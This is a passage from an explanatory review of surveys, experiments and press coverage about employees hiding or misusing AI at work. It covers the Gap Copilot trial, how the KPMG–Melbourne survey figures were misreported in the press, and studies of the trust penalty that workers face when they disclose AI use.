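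*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to an ordinary workplace. The Microsoft team ran a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had access to Microsoft's Copilot. One group received standard training in Copilot's features. The other learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", giving it context and refining its answers over several rounds. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company, and another AI model graded the responses.

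Average scores did not differ significantly, at 18.1 out of 20 for the "thought partner" group and 17.3 for the standard group. More of the "thought partner" group got full marks (77% against 62%). But 55% of that group never submitted a document, compared with 37% of the standard group, so the advantage could reflect who finished. The trial had no untrained group, and it measured the quality of documents, not whether people checked facts or protected company data.

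Farach and colleagues tested a rule as well as training. Earlier that day, they told pairs in the "thought partner" group to discuss a plan on a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript, while the other pairs worked however they liked. The pairs with the rule averaged 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for the others, and 27% of them produced no document, against 4% of the others. The pairs with the rule worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, but the team calculated that tiredness was unlikely to explain a gap this large. A bigger problem was that few people managed to follow the rule. Of the 165 participants whose behaviour the team could classify, 77 never met their partner on a call and only 37 used Copilot with their partner as instructed.

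## Press coverage and what other kinds of study show

KPMG and the University of Melbourne announced the survey's findings in a press release at the end of April 2025. Gillespie and Lockey also wrote an article, *Major survey finds most people use AI regularly at work* (2025), for The Conversation, which publishes academics' writing for general readers and lets other outlets republish it. Most news stories followed the press release, which was less precise in places than the survey report, and some journalists made the wording less precise still.

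### How the wording changed

The biggest change was to the description of the 57% figure for hidden use. In the main text of their report, Gillespie and colleagues wrote that these employees had presented AI content as their own or had avoided revealing that they used AI. The release replaced "or" with "and", so that 57% of employees "hide their use of AI and present AI-generated work as their own". Neither wording fits the 57%, which is probably the average of the percentages for the two answers (58%), with a small difference from rounding.

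The trade news site TechInformed repeated the "and". *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work* (Shibu, 2025) described the 57% as people who had used AI without disclosing it, and added that they had passed off AI-generated work as their own. Human Resources Director's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* kept an "or" and gave the Australian figure as 51%.

One headline about AI use said that over half of workers "hide it from their bosses". Business Insider appears to have published it first, on 28 April 2025, and Gillespie and colleagues list the story on their study's web page. But the team hadn't asked workers whom they were hiding their AI use from. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* also describes employees using AI without their bosses' knowledge. It reports that one in five employees saw less communication and collaboration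 because of AI, but omits the 42% who saw more.

The release and press coverage also presented occasional lapses as habits. The release said that 66% of employees "rely" on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, but this figure includes people who had done so only rarely. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* reported that two-thirds do not evaluate accuracy. Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*, wrote that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI's results before using them, but 56% in the survey said they verified accuracy most of the time or always. Desmarais also wrote that a vast majority of people use AI every day, but only 17% of the workers used it at work daily or on most days.

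Some errors made the findings look smaller. The release and the Conversation article both reported that 58% of employees "intentionally" use AI at work, but 58% is the share who use it regularly, and 73% use it intentionally at all. Other errors were simple mix-ups. HR Grapevine reported that 82% of workers in emerging economies and 65% in advanced ones trust AI, but the release gives those figures as the shares of people who report benefits from AI. About three in five people in emerging economies trust it, compared with two in five in advanced ones.

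In their Conversation article, Gillespie and Lockey described hidden use more carefully than the release did, reporting the two answers separately. Their mistaken figure of 66% for using AI without knowing whether it was allowed appears on both Startup Daily and the New Zealand site NZCity, so the error was probably in the original article.

### The American figures

KPMG's American firm issued its own press release, *The American Trust in AI Paradox*, on 29 April 2025. The table below combines figures from the release with those in the US summary by Gillespie and colleagues.

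| Conduct, among workers who use AI | All 47 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in inappropriate ways | 47% | 44% |
| Broke policies or guidelines | 44% | 44% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 58% |
| Put in less effort | 72% | 64% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 56% | 57% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 55% | 50% |
| "Non-transparent" use | 57% | 53% |

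The American sample had 1,019 people, including those without jobs. If two-thirds of them worked, as in the survey as a whole, and two-thirds of those workers used AI, the workplace figures come from about 450 people. Chance could move each figure by about 5 points. Americans are probably less likely than average to rely on AI output without evaluating it or to put in less effort, but the smaller differences may be due to chance.

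KPMG's release describes the 53% in two ways. Near the top it is the share of workers who present AI-generated content as their own, and further down it is the share who avoid disclosing their use of AI, "often" presenting the content as their own. The US summary gives 50% for presenting content as one's own, so the 53% is probably another average, here of the two behaviors. That would mean about 56% had avoided revealing their use.

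The business news site Quartz then reported that 53% of workers were concealing their AI use "entirely". The survey didn't measure complete concealment, and someone who once avoided mentioning ChatGPT to a colleague counts towards the figure. Quartz also blamed "unchecked" use for the mistakes that 57% had made, though the team hadn't asked whether people checked the work containing the mistakes. It quoted a sentence about "shadow AI" from the Conversation article as if it came from the survey report.

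KPMG's release caused some of the confusion. It describes 44% of workers as "knowingly" using AI improperly, but the survey asked about use that "could be considered inappropriate", which a worker might recognise only afterwards. It also states that half of the US workforce use AI tools without knowing whether they are allowed to, but the correct figure is half of the workers who use AI, or about a third of the workforce.

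The upload figure is easy to misread too. KPMG wrote that 44% use AI in ways their employers haven't authorised, "with 46% uploading" sensitive company information and intellectual property. The 46% is almost certainly a share of all AI users, because the two matching figures worldwide are 48% and 49%. If it were a share of the 44%, only about 20% of AI users would be uploaders. Because 46% is larger than 44%, some people must have uploaded material without believing they broke a policy.

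### What Gillespie told reporters

In an interview with HR Grapevine, Gillespie gave three reasons for hidden use. People feel pressure to use the tools to keep up. When an employer bans generative AI, they hide what they are doing. There is also what Gillespie called "a seductive element": once people have seen the benefits, they are tempted to carry on even when it breaks the rules. (The article also quotes Gillespie describing employees' use as "inappropriate, complex, and non-transparent", where "complex" is probably a mishearing of "complacent".)

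The survey supports the first reason to some extent, since 48% feared being left behind. It gives weaker support for the second, because its comparison of employers with and without bans looked at whether employees broke policy, not whether they hid their AI use. Temptation could plausibly explain why people who should know the rules still break them, but the team didn't measure it.

In the American release, Steve Chase, a vice chair at KPMG, put more of the blame on a lack of approved tools. Chase said that people who aren't given access to AI will find a way to use it anyway, and that KPMG was seeing this among clients that had been slow to provide it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because at least 12% of the AI users in the global survey used free public tools as well as their employer's.

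### Records of what employees upload

Software that monitors company computers can record what employees paste into AI tools, so the data doesn't depend on their memory or honesty. Gillespie and Lockey wrote that their upload figure "aligns with" other research in which 27% of the content employees put into AI tools was sensitive. They didn't name the research in the text.

The two figures can't confirm each other, because the 48% is a share of people and the 27% is a share of content. Suppose everyone in an office pasted in one customer list and 99 harmless requests. All of them would count as uploaders, but only 1% of the content would be sensitive. A few people in payroll could also produce most of an employer's sensitive uploads while everyone else used AI to polish emails.

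Records like these could settle questions that the survey leaves open, such as how often the same person uploads customer data. But they depend on how the software classifies sensitive data, and a company's monitoring usually won't cover an employee's own phone. They also can't show whether the employee knew the rule.

Disciplinary cases give more detail about individual incidents. Quartz reported that 28 employees of KPMG Australia had used AI to cheat in internal exams. One was a partner, who was fined $10,000 for cheating in a training exam on AI ethics. The case is awkward for KPMG because it sells advice on trusted AI. Such cases only include people who were caught, so they can't show how common the conduct is.

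### What disclosure costs employees

Experiments can test whether employees have a good reason to hide their use of AI. A researcher describes the same piece of work to different people, tells only some of them that AI was involved, and compares their reactions. Any difference beyond chance must come from the mention of AI.

Samuel Meyers and Yochanan Bigman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, with Roman Briker of the WHU business school in Germany, published six studies of this question in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Israeli science magazine Hayadan that five were economic games in which participants chose whether to trust another person and earned real money depending on the choice. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. The sixth was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by their graduate students.

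In one experiment, supervisors trusted employees who had worked without AI 68% of the time and those who had used it 24% of the time. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that the supervisors were not judging the quality of the work. This large drop comes from a single experiment, though, and a manager who has worked with someone for years has much more evidence for judging them than a participant in a game does.

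The press disagreed about whether an employer can prevent the penalty. Tangermann wrote that it persists even in workplaces that encourage AI. Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, reported that it harms employees unless company policy explicitly encourages AI use. Blizovsky reported the same, and wrote that merely permitting AI was not enough. With explicit encouragement, the penalty shrank until it was no longer statistically significant, so the team couldn't distinguish it from zero, though it may still have existed.

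Earlier experiments had similar results. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 of them with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* summarises the work. People were trusted even less when someone else exposed their use, so hiding it is risky. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, hiding AI use preserves more trust on average only when the chance of being found out is below one half. That chance may be close to zero for a routine email, but it is much higher for a report with invented references.

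Atlassian, which sells workplace software, found a similar penalty. Workers who said they had used AI were rated well below those who didn't mention it on effort, though those who said they had used it to help their team were rated 11 percentage points higher than those who said they had used it to save themselves time. At companies that celebrate AI use, the impression of laziness almost disappeared. Atlassian has a commercial interest in such companies, but its result fits that of Meyers and colleagues.

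These studies all show how other people react to AI use, but they don't show that fear of the reaction is why employees keep quiet. A study by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers at the University of Southern California addresses the motive more directly. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* reports their finding that mistrust of the organisation discourages workers from being open about AI.

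Together, the studies strengthen Lockey and Gillespie's case for making it safe to talk about AI at work. They also make it look unfair to simply tell employees to disclose their AI use, because an employee who obeys may lose a manager's trust while a colleague who ignores the instruction loses nothing. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a paper on how professionals manage what others can see of their AI use, argues that policies which ignore who can inspect the work will produce disclosures that comply with the rule while concealment continues.

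### Passive use and trust in AI

A 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* compared passive and collaborative use of AI among about 270 professionals. Passive use is close to what Gillespie and colleagues mean by complacent use, but the study looked at its effect on the worker. According to a 2026 Russian-language report by NEWSru.co.il, passive use can lower employees' confidence in themselves, their sense of responsibility and their feeling that the work is meaningful. A manager wouldn't find these effects by checking the output for errors. They give some support to Gillespie and colleagues' worry about dependence, although losing confidence in a skill is different from losing the skill.

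The results of a later survey differ slightly on who depends on AI too much. In *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, Batchelder (2026) describes a survey that Charter, a workplace research company, conducted of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees, and the youngest workers were more sceptical.

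Gillespie and colleagues also found more inappropriate and complacent use among high earners, who presumably include many of the same managers. But they found more among people under 35 too, which is harder to reconcile with the other survey. The two surveys measured different things, and a young employee who distrusts ChatGPT may still skip checking its output when a deadline is close. Age groups may also have changed in the nearly two years between the surveys.

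### Whether AI use at work has changed

The survey's fieldwork ended in mid-January 2025. AI use at work has grown since then, at least in the United States, where Gallup's repeated surveys of employees show a rapid rise between 2023 and early 2026. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026. Among those whose employers provided AI tools, 67% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 52% of managers and 46% of employees who didn't manage anyone.

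In the earlier survey, 24% of workers in advanced economies used AI at least weekly. Comparing this with Gallup's figures exaggerates the growth in use, because those figures exclude workers whose employers provided no AI tools.

Employees may also have become more open about using AI. In Atlassian's study, nearly 80% of knowledge workers said they were entirely transparent with managers and peers about their use. That is hard to reconcile with the Melbourne survey, in which 61% of AI users had avoided revealing it, even though the 61% includes people who did so rarely. Attitudes may have changed, as WalkMe's American figures for passing off AI work also suggest. But Atlassian asked only knowledge workers, and people who consider themselves open may not remember every time they used AI without mentioning it.

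Evidence on rule-breaking is less encouraging. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by PagerDuty, another software company, in which 66% of office professionals had done work with AI tools they thought were not permitted. The share was 72% at organisations with at least 1,500 people and 60% at smaller ones. In the Melbourne survey, 44% of AI users said they had broken policies or guidelines. The questions and samples differ too much to show that rule-breaking has increased, but PagerDuty's results don't suggest that it has become rare.

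The American Management Association, which trains managers, surveyed 1,365 professionals and reported the results in *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* (2026). It found that employees' trust in how their managers handle AI is rising as employers improve their governance and training, but employees' use of unapproved tools is also growing rapidly. Similarly, in the Melbourne survey, misuse was more common among trained employees, and policy-breaking was more common where employers had policies.
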